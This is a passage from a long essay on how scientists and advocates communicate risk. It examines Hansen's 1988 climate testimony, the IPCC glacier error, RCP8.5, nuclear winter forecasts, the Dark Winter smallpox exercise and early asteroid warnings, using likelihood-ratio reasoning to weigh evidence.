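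*The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes to a book on the history of climate denial, defend Wirth's first version and blame his retraction on the poisonous politics of climate change. They quote a book Schneider published a year after the hearing, in which he says Wirth had picked the day months earlier because it was known for being hot. This is fairly good evidence about the date, but it doesn't show that anyone opened a window. *Newsweek* printed the windows story in August 2007, but Wirth had told it on television four months earlier, so the magazine may have been repeating him.

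The temperature of the hearing room, whoever was responsible for it, was not evidence about whether the planet was warming. The hot summer was weak evidence, and its strength can be calculated from Hansen's own figures. He counted a summer as hot if it would have ranked among the warmest third in 1951–1980, and he estimated that greenhouse warming had raised the chance of one from 33% to somewhere between 40% and 60%. One hot summer in one place therefore had a likelihood ratio of between 0.40 / 0.33 and 0.60 / 0.33, or about 1.2 to 1.8, which gave the senators good reason to think it slightly more likely that the planet was warming.

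Hansen's main argument was much stronger. Hansen (2021) explains in *1988*, a draft chapter of his memoirs, that global temperature had risen by 0.4°C in two decades. That was about three times the typical year-to-year fluctuation of 0.13°C, and he put the chance of a fluctuation that big at less than 1%. Greenhouse theory predicted warming of almost 0.2°C a decade, close to what had happened. If we suppose that the theory gave an even chance of at least 0.4°C of warming, the likelihood ratio is at least 0.5 / 0.01, or 50. A senator who started at 20% should then have moved to about 93%.

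That calculation assumes that the climate has no slow natural swings much larger than its annual fluctuations, and many of Hansen's colleagues were not ready to make that assumption. At a NASA meeting on the morning of the hearing, a senior scientist said that no respectable scientist would claim to have detected human-made warming. Hansen replied that he knew one who was about to. He also had evidence that did not depend on how much the surface had warmed. The upper atmosphere was cooling while the surface warmed, as greenhouse theory predicts, whereas a brighter sun should have warmed both.

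By his own account, Hansen was 99% confident that the warming was not a chance fluctuation, but claimed only "a high degree of confidence" about its cause. The *New York Times* applied the 99% figure, his best-known number, to the cause, reporting that he was 99% certain that carbon dioxide and other artificial gases had caused the warming. Hansen thought the article conveyed his message accurately, perhaps because he had little doubt about the cause either.

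He was less happy with the other coverage, most of which wrongly said that he had blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect. The witnesses had agreed that nobody could attribute a particular drought to it. So he took a pair of large dice to a Sunday television programme. The first, for the climate of 1951–1980, had two red faces for hot summers, and the second, for the end of the century, had four. Schneider had this kind of metaphor in mind, since loaded dice are worrying but still leave each roll uncertain.

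Hansen did not always choose full disclosure. In his testimony he had speculated about how ocean temperatures might bring hot air to the Midwest, although his model could not reliably simulate such a regional effect. Jerome Namias, the country's most respected weather forecaster, was furious. A colleague asked Hansen for a written clarification to read out at the National Academy of Sciences. Hansen knew that Namias was partly right, but he refused. One reason was scientific: he thought nothing he could honestly write would satisfy Namias, who denied any connection between the drought and the greenhouse effect. He also felt the temptation Schneider described, fearing that attention to even a minor flaw might spoil whatever good the testimony had done.

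Hansen himself thinks a more serious fault of the testimony was that he emphasised only drought. Warming makes droughts worse in dry places and rain heavier in wet ones, but he worried that saying both might sound fishy to the public.

### How the projections fared

Hansen also showed the senators projections of future temperature under three scenarios. In Scenario A, greenhouse gas emissions kept growing at their current rates, while B and C assumed lower emissions. He had told the Senate in 1987 that B was the most plausible, though he guessed the world was heading for somewhere between A and B.

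A projection of this kind can fail in two ways. The modeller may be wrong about how much greenhouse gas people will emit, or wrong about how strongly the climate will respond. Only the second is a mistake about climate science. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, separated the two for models published between 1970 and 2007. They first compared the projected warming with the observed warming over the same years. Then they compared

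warming per unit of forcing = change in temperature / change in forcing

in the model and in the real world, where forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. By Hausfather's count, 14 of 17 projections agreed with observations on the second test. All of them came before the warming they were tested on, so nobody could have adjusted the models to fit it.

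Hansen's 1988 model was among the less accurate. It got the direction right and the speed roughly right, but it predicted too much warming. Scenario B implied a warming of about 0.28°C a decade. RealClimate's *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018), a post on a blog run by climate scientists, calculates that the trend would have been 0.20–0.22°C with forcings closer to the real ones, which is very close to what happened. The model was probably also too sensitive. It warmed by 4.2°C when carbon dioxide doubled. The post suggests that 3.6°C would have matched better, and Skeptical Science's *What do we learn from James Hansen's 1988 prediction?* suggests about 3°C.

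Some of the people vouching for these models have a stake in them. Gavin Schmidt, one of Hausfather's co-authors, went on to run the institute that Hansen had directed. But the team published its data and code, so critics can repeat the comparison. The scientists also avoid overstating individual successes. RealClimate (2019) calls the accuracy of the best early model, published in 1972, somewhat fortuitous.

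Sceptics of global warming filtered the evidence too. In 1998 the climatologist Patrick Michaels told Congress that Hansen's forecast had been wrong by 300%. According to Grist, he erased Scenarios B and C and showed the legislators only Scenario A. The line for Scenario A was genuine, but on its own it would have made Hansen's model look useless.

### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. In 2007 its volume on climate impacts wrongly stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, or even sooner, if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. Hundreds of millions of people live along rivers that rise in those mountains, so this would have been one of the most urgent findings in the volume if it had been correct.

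The IPCC took the date from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which took it from a 1999 article in *New Scientist*. The article got it from an interview with the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain, who later described his remark as speculation. None of these sources was a peer-reviewed study. *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley, Kargel and colleagues, 2010) also points to a 1996 report by a Russian glaciologist that estimated how far all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink by 2350.

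The passage should have made even readers who knew nothing about its sources suspicious. It said that the Himalayan glaciers would probably be gone by 2035, and then that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by that year, which would leave a fifth of it. The 500,000 figure was also many times their true area.

When the mistake became news in January 2010, the *Mail on Sunday* quoted Murari Lal, who had jointly led the chapter on Asia, as saying that the authors thought highlighting the claim would influence policymakers and encourage them to act. It also reported that he had known the claim was not based on peer-reviewed research. Lal denied saying this and told the blog *Climate Progress* that the authors had followed the IPCC's rules.

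The dispute affects how much to distrust the rest of the chapter. If the authors included a doubtful claim because it would move politicians, readers have reason to recheck every alarming statement in the chapter. If they were careless, the mistakes could either overstate or understate the danger. A contested newspaper quotation isn't enough to settle which happened, and carelessness would explain the error. An author who wanted to frighten ministers would also have had good reason to put the date in the volume's summary for policymakers, but it did not appear there.

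The IPCC admitted that month that it had not properly applied its own standards of evidence. The United Nations and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's report, published in August 2010, concluded that the IPCC's assessments had been successful overall. But it found that reviewers had questioned the glacier passage before publication and that the authors had not adequately addressed their comments. It recommended giving the editors who oversee the review more power to insist that authors answer reviewers' comments.

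The council's more general criticism received less attention. In the summary of the same volume, the authors had assigned high confidence to some statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to be proved wrong. An official who relied on those ratings would have trusted some claims too much, even though none was as badly wrong as the one about the glaciers. The council also warned the IPCC's leaders that straying into advocacy could only damage its credibility.

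The IPCC was right that Himalayan glaciers are shrinking but badly wrong about how fast. *The Hindu Kush Himalaya Assessment* (2019), edited by Philippus Wester and others, projects that glaciers in the region will lose about a third of their ice by 2100 even if global warming stops at 1.5°C, and more if it doesn't. The IPCC's error hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether climate change is real, but the date was the most important part of the claim for a water minister deciding which reservoirs to build in the next 20 years.

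### A worst case becomes "business as usual"

People could be misled about RCP8.5 without anyone getting a fact wrong. RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", a possible future course of greenhouse gases that modelling teams share so that they can compare results. The 8.5 is the forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Researchers designed the pathway to represent the high end of what might happen without climate policy. Over the following decade, scientists and journalists often called it "business as usual", as though the world was heading there unless governments acted.

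In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to presenting a high-emissions pathway as the likely result of inaction. The pathway would lead to almost 5°C of warming by 2100, but they expected about 3°C under the policies already in place. It would also require burning about five times as much coal by the end of the century, which is more than some estimates of how much could ever be mined. They worried that presenting the pathway as likely would make the problem seem hopeless and cutting emissions look more expensive than it is.

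Most of the studies that used RCP8.5 made conditional claims: if emissions follow this path, a certain harm will result. But readers want to know how likely the harm is, and that also depends on how likely the path is:

P(harm) = P(harm given the path) × P(path) + P(harm given another path) × P(another path)

Suppose a study finds that a port has an 80% chance of serious flooding this century if emissions follow RCP8.5, and a 20% chance otherwise. The overall chance of flooding is 50% if RCP8.5 has a 50% chance of happening, but only 23% if RCP8.5 has a 5% chance. In the second case, a journalist who reports only the 80% figure quotes the study correctly but gives the port's owners a figure more than three times too high.

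Some researchers defended the scenario. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, showed that total emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of the pathway, and argued that it was still the best match up to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters replied that this was largely a coincidence, because the pathway had too much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and too little from changes in land use. The two errors cancel out in the early years but not later, when the scenario's coal use rises steeply. A better defence is that a warming climate might release more carbon than expected from soils and permafrost, so concentrations would be high even if people emitted less than the scenario assumes. Planners also have good reason to test a dam or a nuclear plant against an unlikely extreme, as long as they know it is unlikely.

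The scientists who build these scenarios have since revised them. In its 2021 report, the IPCC still used a scenario similar to RCP8.5, but described its likelihood as low given recent developments in energy. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next generation of climate models, dropped emissions that high from their 2025 proposal, calling them implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends in emissions.

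The change came partly because the world changed. Far fewer people in 2011 expected solar power to become so cheap, so a researcher who used RCP8.5 then was not necessarily exaggerating. As the evidence accumulated, describing the scenario as the expected future became harder to excuse.

### Twelve years left

In October 2018 the IPCC reported on what it would take to keep global warming to 1.5°C. In scenarios that achieved this with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. The *Guardian*'s headline said that the world had 12 years to limit a climate change catastrophe. In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said her generation feared that the world would end in 12 years. She later said that nobody should have taken this literally.

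The original statement gave the conditions for meeting a target. It would be true even if 1.6°C of warming were only slightly worse than 1.5°C, which is the case as far as anyone knows. The slogan turned a target that governments had chosen into a date on which some natural event would occur.

Myles Allen, a physicist and a lead author of the IPCC report, asked campaigners to stop saying there were 12 years left. In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (2019), he explained that the IPCC had not identified 1.5°C as a threshold for sudden catastrophe. Warming was already causing harm, and each further half a degree would cause more. He worried about what young protesters would conclude in 2030 if emissions had not fallen and the world had not ended.

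A deadline is easy to remember and gives a politician a reason to act this year. It also has some basis in the science, because carbon dioxide accumulates and a ten-year delay makes any given target harder to meet. But people will eventually check whether the deadline was right, and they will probably check the version they remember. According to the World Meteorological Organization, 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. The 1.5°C limit that governments agreed on refers to a long-term average, so one year does not breach it. But someone who thought civilisation would collapse at 1.5°C has already seen some evidence against that belief, and may wrongly count it against climate science as a whole.

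### What climate messages change

Psychologists have tested many climate messages, mostly on the public rather than on officials, and the effects tend to be small. But advocates who shade the truth usually assume that doing so works.

Telling people how far scientists agree is one of the most studied ways to communicate about climate change. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues randomly assigned 10,527 people to three groups. One read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second also read that 88% agree that it is a crisis. The control group read neither.

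| Outcome of the 97% message | Change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief in climate change | 0.06 to 0.10, depending on the question |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05, which could be chance |
| Support for public action | No direct effect |

The message was very effective at correcting a mistake about scientists but did little to change what people believed about the climate. It worked better on people who had started with a poor opinion of climate scientists and on those with right-leaning views, so it did not polarise them. Adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference, so honest communicators can leave that claim out without being less persuasive. The first figure is evidence in the ordinary sense, since it summarises what experts have concluded on a question in their field. Calling something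 a crisis is partly a value judgement, which Schneider wanted scientists to keep separate from factual claims.

Gloomy messages have more complicated effects. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information on social media. They also gave people a tedious number-checking task and had real trees planted according to how much of it each person did.

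A passage of alarming facts about the effects of climate change, meant to arouse negative emotions, increased sharing by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But the people who read it did less of the tree-planting task, so fewer trees were planted. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. Making climate change feel closer to home raised belief in it the most, by 2.3%. No intervention led people to plant more trees, and several led them to plant fewer, perhaps because some participants were already tired when they reached the task.

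A campaigner who judged messages by how often people shared them, which is the easiest outcome to count, would therefore choose the gloomy one. That would be a bad choice if the aim was to get people to make an effort. The experiment also measured only immediate reactions to a single message, so it cannot show how years of alarming headlines affect people. Experimenters also don't always know why a message works. *But Is That Mediator Really the Cause?* (Coleman, Thorson and Chen, 2025) points out that most studies of why messages work offer only correlations.

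### Do scientists understate the danger?

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that climate scientists tend to predict less than the evidence supports, rather than exaggerate, because they value restraint, scepticism and moderation so highly. Scientists look foolish or political if they raise a false alarm, but seldom suffer for being too cautious.

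Climate scientists compared past projections with what had happened. Sea level was rising by about 3.3 millimetres a year, although the IPCC's best estimate in 2001 had been less than 2, and Arctic sea ice was disappearing faster than most models had projected. In the same 2007 assessment that contained the glacier error, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. Those figures left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because the IPCC did not think it understood this well enough to give a number. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but many readers probably remembered only the range.

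This is good evidence that scientists sometimes understate, and it fits what we know about how they write. But Brysse and colleagues were looking for underestimates, and projections of global temperature were not consistently too low; Hansen's was too high. Temperature projections were about right on average, but scientists underestimated sea level rise and the loss of Arctic ice, and greatly overestimated how fast the Himalayan glaciers would melt. An official who routinely halved scientists' projections would therefore have done badly on sea level, while doubling them would have led to bad errors on almost everything else.

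Scientists can also be cautious in order to be effective. Whether they leave out the ice sheets to sound responsible or the caveats to sound urgent, they are letting the audience's likely reaction affect what they tell it.

### What an advocate's mistake shows about the science

After the glacier error, some commentators concluded that climate science as a whole was unreliable. How far the error supported that conclusion depends on how much more likely it was if the main findings were wrong than if they were right. The 2007 volume on impacts ran to nearly a thousand pages. Suppose a volume of that length had a 90% chance of containing one embarrassing blunder if its main conclusions were right, and a 99% chance if they were wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91, so someone who was 95% confident in the main conclusions should drop to about 94.5%. Dozens of blunders, all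 in the alarming direction, would have justified a much larger drop, because they would be far more likely if the authors had been slanting the evidence.

The error cast much more doubt on claims that had entered the report in the same way. A date in the Asia chapter came from a magazine interview, which is a strong reason to check the chapter's other unreviewed sources. It is no reason to doubt the temperature record or the cooling of the upper atmosphere, since neither depends on that chapter. Similarly, Namias was right that Hansen should not have speculated about air currents over the Midwest, but Hansen's main conclusions did not rest on that speculation, and he could have withdrawn it with little damage to his scientific case.

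The same reasoning applies to advocates who turn out to be right. The planet warmed much as Hansen had said it would, but that doesn't make the heat in the hearing room a better argument, because the room would have been just as hot if he had been wrong.

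## What do the warnings about nuclear winter, smallpox and asteroids show?

Anyone can now check Hansen's forecasts against more than thirty years of thermometer readings. Scientists warned in 1983 that a nuclear war would freeze the land and starve most of the survivors, but that forecast has had no such test. The American government later heard warnings about a terrorist attack with smallpox, which has never happened, and about asteroids, whose paths astronomers can calculate decades ahead.

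### Soot and sunlight

A nuclear explosion over a city would start fires across a wide area. If they merged into a firestorm, the hot air would carry soot upwards. Sunlight would heat the dark soot and the air around it, which would make it rise further. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere. But the stratosphere, which begins about eight to ten miles up, is above the rain clouds, so soot that got there could stay for months or years and spread around the world. The ground beneath would become dark and cold. Crops would fail, and people would starve in countries that no bomb had hit.

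The idea of nuclear winter came partly from Mars. When the spacecraft Mariner 9 arrived there in 1971, a dust storm covered the planet, and the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues saw that the surface had cooled under the dust. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, reports that they tried similar calculations on volcanic eruptions and the results agreed well with measurements. They then studied nuclear war in *Nuclear winter* (1983), a paper in *Science* by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, usually called TTAPS after their initials. TTAPS found that a war of several thousand megatons could cut daylight to a few per cent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, about 80 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

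A thick enough layer of soot would certainly cool the ground. The hard part is working out how much soot there would be:

smoke = area burned × fuel burned per unit of area × fraction of that fuel that rises as smoke

*Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983), an article in the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*, gives the figures for the main TTAPS scenario, a 5,000-megaton war. The last column shows their products.

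| | Area burned | Fuel burned per km² | Share rising as smoke | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner cities | 12,000 km² | 100,000 tonnes | 1.1% | 13 million tonnes |
| Suburbs | 230,000 km² | 15,000 tonnes | 3.6% | 124 million tonnes |

That makes 137 million tonnes. Sagan put the threshold for severe effects, very roughly, at 100 million. If the suburban fires burned only half as much fuel as he assumed, the total would be 75 million, below the threshold. Such errors were quite possible. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for ‘nuclear winter’ studies* (1986) found that published estimates of the smoke varied so much that the effects on the climate could be either minor or massive.

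### Ten million readers before the journal

Most Americans first heard of nuclear winter from *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, more than 10 million people received the issue of 30 October 1983, which contained Sagan's article. The scientists announced their findings at a conference in Washington over the next two days. Almost 100 scientists had already reviewed the work at a meeting in April, but *Science* did not publish the full paper, TTAPS, until 23 December, so outsiders who doubted the magazine article had to wait nearly eight weeks to read it.

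In *Parade*, Sagan conceded that the effects might be more modest than he and his colleagues had calculated, but he thought it likelier that they had missed further harms. He described the remaining arguments among scientists as matters of detail. He also wrote that a war of only 100 megatons, fought entirely over cities, could be almost as bad for the climate as the main scenario. He called human extinction "a real possibility", where the *Science* paper said only that the possibility "cannot be excluded".

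The *Foreign Affairs* article was more careful. Sagan opened it by saying that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than others do. He explained that the TTAPS model was one-dimensional, so it followed soot up and down but did not include its movement around the globe. He thought including this movement might reduce the cooling in the Northern Hemisphere by about 30%, for instance from 40°C to 30°C. He left this correction out of the rest of the article "to provide a small margin of safety", and also left out an effect that would have made the cold last longer.

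Adding a margin of safety to a forecast makes it less accurate. Officials often add their own margin when lives are at stake, so an official who receives a forecast that already includes one may well end up planning for a worse outcome than either the official or the scientist expects.

Sagan thought the findings led to the "apparently inescapable" conclusion that governments should cut their nuclear arsenals to a small percentage of their size at the time. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, a review of the science and politics, put his proposed limit at 500 to 2,000 warheads. The two superpowers then had almost 50,000 nuclear weapons.

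Many people avoided the conclusion, and as Rueter and Kalil point out in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, hawks and doves each found support in nuclear winter for what they already wanted. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the possible effects on the climate only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which it took to mean maintaining deterrence. President Reagan used nuclear winter to justify his proposed missile defence, and Soviet officials cited it as a reason for the United States to accept Soviet arms-control proposals. Even someone who accepted every number in TTAPS could choose other policies. Most of the soot would come from cities, so a treaty against targeting them would prevent much of the cooling without any cut in warheads, if both sides kept to it in a war.

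Sagan's fame both helped and hurt the idea of nuclear winter. Smithsonian magazine reports that he was not a major scientific contributor to TTAPS, but the public tended to associate nuclear winter with him alone, and people's feelings about him affected what they thought of the science. His critics found him arrogant. They also knew that he opposed the arms race, which was at least a reason to check his choice of assumptions.

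### From winter to autumn

The best-known correction was *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), published in *Foreign Affairs* by Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, the climatologist who later described the conflict between being effective and being honest. It drew on three-dimensional models in which winds moved the smoke and the oceans kept supplying heat to the land. The cooling was smaller and shorter than predicted in 1983. Thompson and Schneider compared it to autumn rather than winter, and thought the original apocalyptic conclusions now had a "vanishingly low level of probability".

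Their correction weakened the claim about extinction much more than the claim about famine. Sagan's article in *Foreign Affairs* had reported that a temperature drop of 12 to 15°C would by itself wipe out American wheat and corn, and that a drop of 1°C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada. A nuclear autumn could therefore still starve a great many people.

Some later models still projected cooling close to the original estimate. In *Climate and Smoke*, their 1990 reappraisal, Turco, Toon and colleagues wrote that they had originally projected average land cooling of 10 to 25°C. Scouras and colleagues report that the improved models of the early 1990s gave 10 to 20°C.

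The Kuwait oil fires of 1991 were a test of sorts. Iraqi forces were preparing to burn the country's oil wells, and Discover (1992) reports that Sagan went on national television on 22 January, when the first ones caught fire. He said that he and his colleagues expected effects like those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which led to "the year without a summer" and widespread crop failures. The Los Angeles Times then published an opinion piece, *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991), which the Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) attributes to Sagan. It warned that smoke over South Asia could bring frosts, and that a single freezing night is enough to destroy the rice crop. It called this uncertain but likely enough to affect both sides' war plans.

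*Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* reports much milder predictions from the British Meteorological Office and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which expected little effect on global temperatures, though perhaps strong cooling nearby. These predictions were much closer to what happened. Temperatures in Kuwait were sometimes 20°F below normal, but the Asian monsoon still arrived. Most of the smoke rose only about two miles. It was half as dark as expected, so sunlight heated it less, and it mixed with water, so rain probably removed it faster. Firefighters put out the last burning well in November, although some early estimates were that it would take three years.

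Turco told Discover that comparisons with nuclear winter were irrelevant, because Kuwait's burning wells produced less than 1% as much smoke as a full nuclear war would. But he had used the same methods for both forecasts, so the failure counts against those methods. Suppose the Kuwait forecast had a 50% chance of failing if the methods were sound for burning cities, and a 90% chance if they were not. Someone who had been 70% confident in the methods should then have dropped to about 56%. The failure is not decisive, because a firestorm in a city could push smoke much higher than burning wells could.

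Turco also said that on television "all the contingencies get dropped out" and a scientist gets stuck with a single prediction. Sagan had spoken for about two minutes. The newspaper article had room for doubts, but its forecast was still too gloomy.

### Forty years later, still arguing about fire

Research on nuclear winter had nearly stopped by 1994. Soot from burning cities would still have blocked sunlight, but the Cold War was over and governments thought a large nuclear war much less likely. Scientists returned to the subject in 2007, using better models to study a smaller war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over each other's cities. They estimated that the war would produce 5 million tonnes of soot, which would cool the world by about 1.25°C for years and reduce rainfall by a tenth. The same group found that 150 million tonnes, from a war between the United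 States and Russia, would cool the world by 7 to 8°C.

In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the war between India and Pakistan and found no nuclear winter. It used the same climate model as a 2014 study that had found cooling of up to 1.6°C. The results differed because the Los Alamos team simulated a fire that sent little soot to great heights. Its critics replied that a densely built city would contain more fuel and could produce a firestorm. A third team, at Lawrence Livermore, then found that the soot would rise high but that its effects would not last as long as the 2014 study had suggested.

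Los Alamos is part of the nuclear weapons establishment, while several of the scientists who predict severe cooling also campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. Their politics may help explain which assumptions each side finds natural, but readers can't use them to judge which side is right. That still requires finding out how much of a modern city would burn.

Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to review the evidence. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), does not settle the argument. The committee ran no models and left out radioactive fallout, which Congress had not asked it to study. It found that uncertainty accumulates at each step from the explosions to their effects on society, and is especially large about what would burn and how people would react. It also noted that many older studies had assumed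 exchanges far larger than today's arsenals allow, and that some had assumed countries would fire every weapon they had, when about half is more likely. It mainly recommended that several teams run their models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists have done for decades. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) describes scientists as divided.

### Did the idea help to end the arms race?

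*How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) supports the claim in its title with quotes from Reagan and Gorbachev. In February 1985 Reagan told the *New York Times* that reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might "wipe out the earth as we know it", and said of nuclear winter, "It's possible." In an interview published in 2000, Gorbachev said the models' results were "a great stimulus to us" to act. The two men signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a class of missiles, and the world's nuclear arsenal has since shrunk by a factor of more than six.

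These quotations show that both men knew about nuclear winter and that Gorbachev, at least, remembered it as important, but not that either would have acted differently without it. Gorbachev also had a failing economy to rescue and, from April 1986, the Chernobyl disaster to deal with. In 1984 a specialist on Soviet strategy told Congress there was no public sign that the idea had changed Soviet military doctrine or civil defence. That was before Gorbachev took power, so it is little evidence about him, but it is a reason not to rely on what Soviet officials said in public. American intelligence analysts also suspected that Moscow might be using the subject for propaganda. *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) examined how far it was doing so, and made no judgement about the science.

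Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had a significant effect on the arms reductions. *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* (Rubinson, 2014) makes a smaller claim that is much easier to support, that nuclear winter influenced the American debate and drew a response in the Soviet Union. Robock and colleagues, two of whom worked on the subject in the 1980s, write that they were proud to have had a role in reducing the arsenals, so they are not neutral judges of how large that role was.

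The journalist Andrew Revkin told The World (2016) that later research pointed to something more like nuclear autumn than nuclear winter, but that the original idea in a way "already did the job". If he is right, people were persuaded by the first and starkest estimate. Those who welcome the arms reductions may be glad of that, but an estimate that is later revised down could also win support for a policy they dislike.

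### A novel and an exercise

The warning about nuclear winter began with a calculation. Two of the best-known warnings about bioterrorism began with invented stories.

President Clinton read Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* soon after it came out in 1997. In the book, a man attacks New York with an engineered virus, made partly from smallpox and the common cold, that drives its victims to chew their own flesh. In *Germs* (2001), the journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad report that the book alarmed Clinton and that he asked officials whether such an attack was plausible. He met scientists and other experts in April 1998. In May he announced that the government would stockpile vaccines and antibiotics, then asked Congress for almost $300 million more to prepare for terrorism.

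The novel was almost worthless as evidence, but Clinton sensibly treated it as a reason to ask experts. He also had real evidence. A Japanese cult had released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995 after failing to spread anthrax. Defectors had described a huge Soviet biological weapons programme, and Iraq had admitted to producing anthrax. Clinton had signed a directive on terrorism before he read the novel, so we can't tell how much of the new money was due to the book.

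The second story was an exercise called Dark Winter, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and three other organisations held at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June 2001. Former senior officials played the members of the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. They were told that terrorists had released smallpox in shopping centres in three states and infected 3,000 people. The country had only 12 million doses of vaccine. By the end of the exercise, two simulated weeks later, 16,000 people had fallen ill and the vaccine was running out. The players also saw a worst-case projection in which the fourth generation of infections brought 3 million cases and a million deaths.

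The organisers had assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. The projection follows from that by simple multiplication, where the first generation is the people infected in the attack:

cases in the fourth generation = 3,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 3 million

If each person infects three others instead, the answer is 3,000 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81,000. That would still be a disaster, but it is 37 times smaller.

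Tara O'Toole, Michael Mair and Thomas Inglesby defended the figure in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002). They had looked at outbreaks that began when travellers brought smallpox into Europe between 1958 and 1973. They argued that a lower figure would be unreasonably optimistic, because few Americans were still immune and doctors who had never seen the disease would be slow to recognise it.

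Other researchers read the history differently. Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a rate of three new infections per patient in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (2001). Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated 3.5 to 6 in *Transmission potential of smallpox in contemporary populations* (2001). A single patient could certainly infect ten or more people before anyone realised what was wrong, but it is much less plausible that this rate would last for three generations of infection, after hospitals had begun isolating patients and frightened people were staying at home. The 1972 epidemic in Yugoslavia infected only 175 people even though doctors missed the first cases, but the government there also vaccinated most of the country.

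Several journalists have reported that Vice-President Cheney received a briefing on Dark Winter on 20 September 2001, nine days after the attacks on New York and Washington. Within weeks of the attacks, someone posted letters containing anthrax that killed five people. In November the government agreed to pay $428 million for 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine. The exercise probably helped officials to think of smallpox in particular, but they would have spent heavily on biodefence after that autumn anyway.

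Using the smallpox vaccine was riskier than buying it, because it could cause serious illness and occasionally death. In December 2002, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate soldiers and about 500,000 civilian health workers. The soldiers had little choice, and the armed forces vaccinated more than 450,000 people within six months. The health workers could refuse, and fewer than 40,000 volunteered, about 8% of the target.

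One reason was that the government would not tell them how likely an attack was. In *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* (2003), Samuel Bozzette and colleagues recommended vaccinating health workers in advance unless an attack was very unlikely, but vaccinating the public only if a large attack was very likely. The risk from the vaccine became clearer almost at once, when doctors monitoring the volunteers found 21 cases of inflammation in or around the heart, which they had not expected from earlier experience with the vaccine. In 2005 a committee of the Institute of Medicine criticised the government for never properly explaining why the programme was necessary. American inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had possessed the smallpox virus.

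The health workers' refusal doesn't show that the danger was imaginary, and the Soviet Union had produced smallpox as a weapon. But Dark Winter started with an attack, so it could show only how badly prepared the country was for one, not whether one would happen. The same problem arises when people warn that AI could help terrorists make a pathogen.

### Asteroids, where the sums can be done

Astronomers can estimate both how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth and how much damage it would do. They get the first from its orbit. The second depends mainly on its energy:

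energy = ½ × mass × speed²

Astronomers learned in March 1998 to be careful about announcing such estimates. Brian Marsden, who ran the international clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that the asteroid 1997 XF11 would pass very close to the Earth in 2028 and that a collision was "not entirely out of the question". The story was on front pages the next morning. By the end of that day, astronomers had found the asteroid in photographs from 1990 and calculated that it would miss by about 600,000 miles. Others had already worked out from Marsden's data that the chance of a collision was practically zero.

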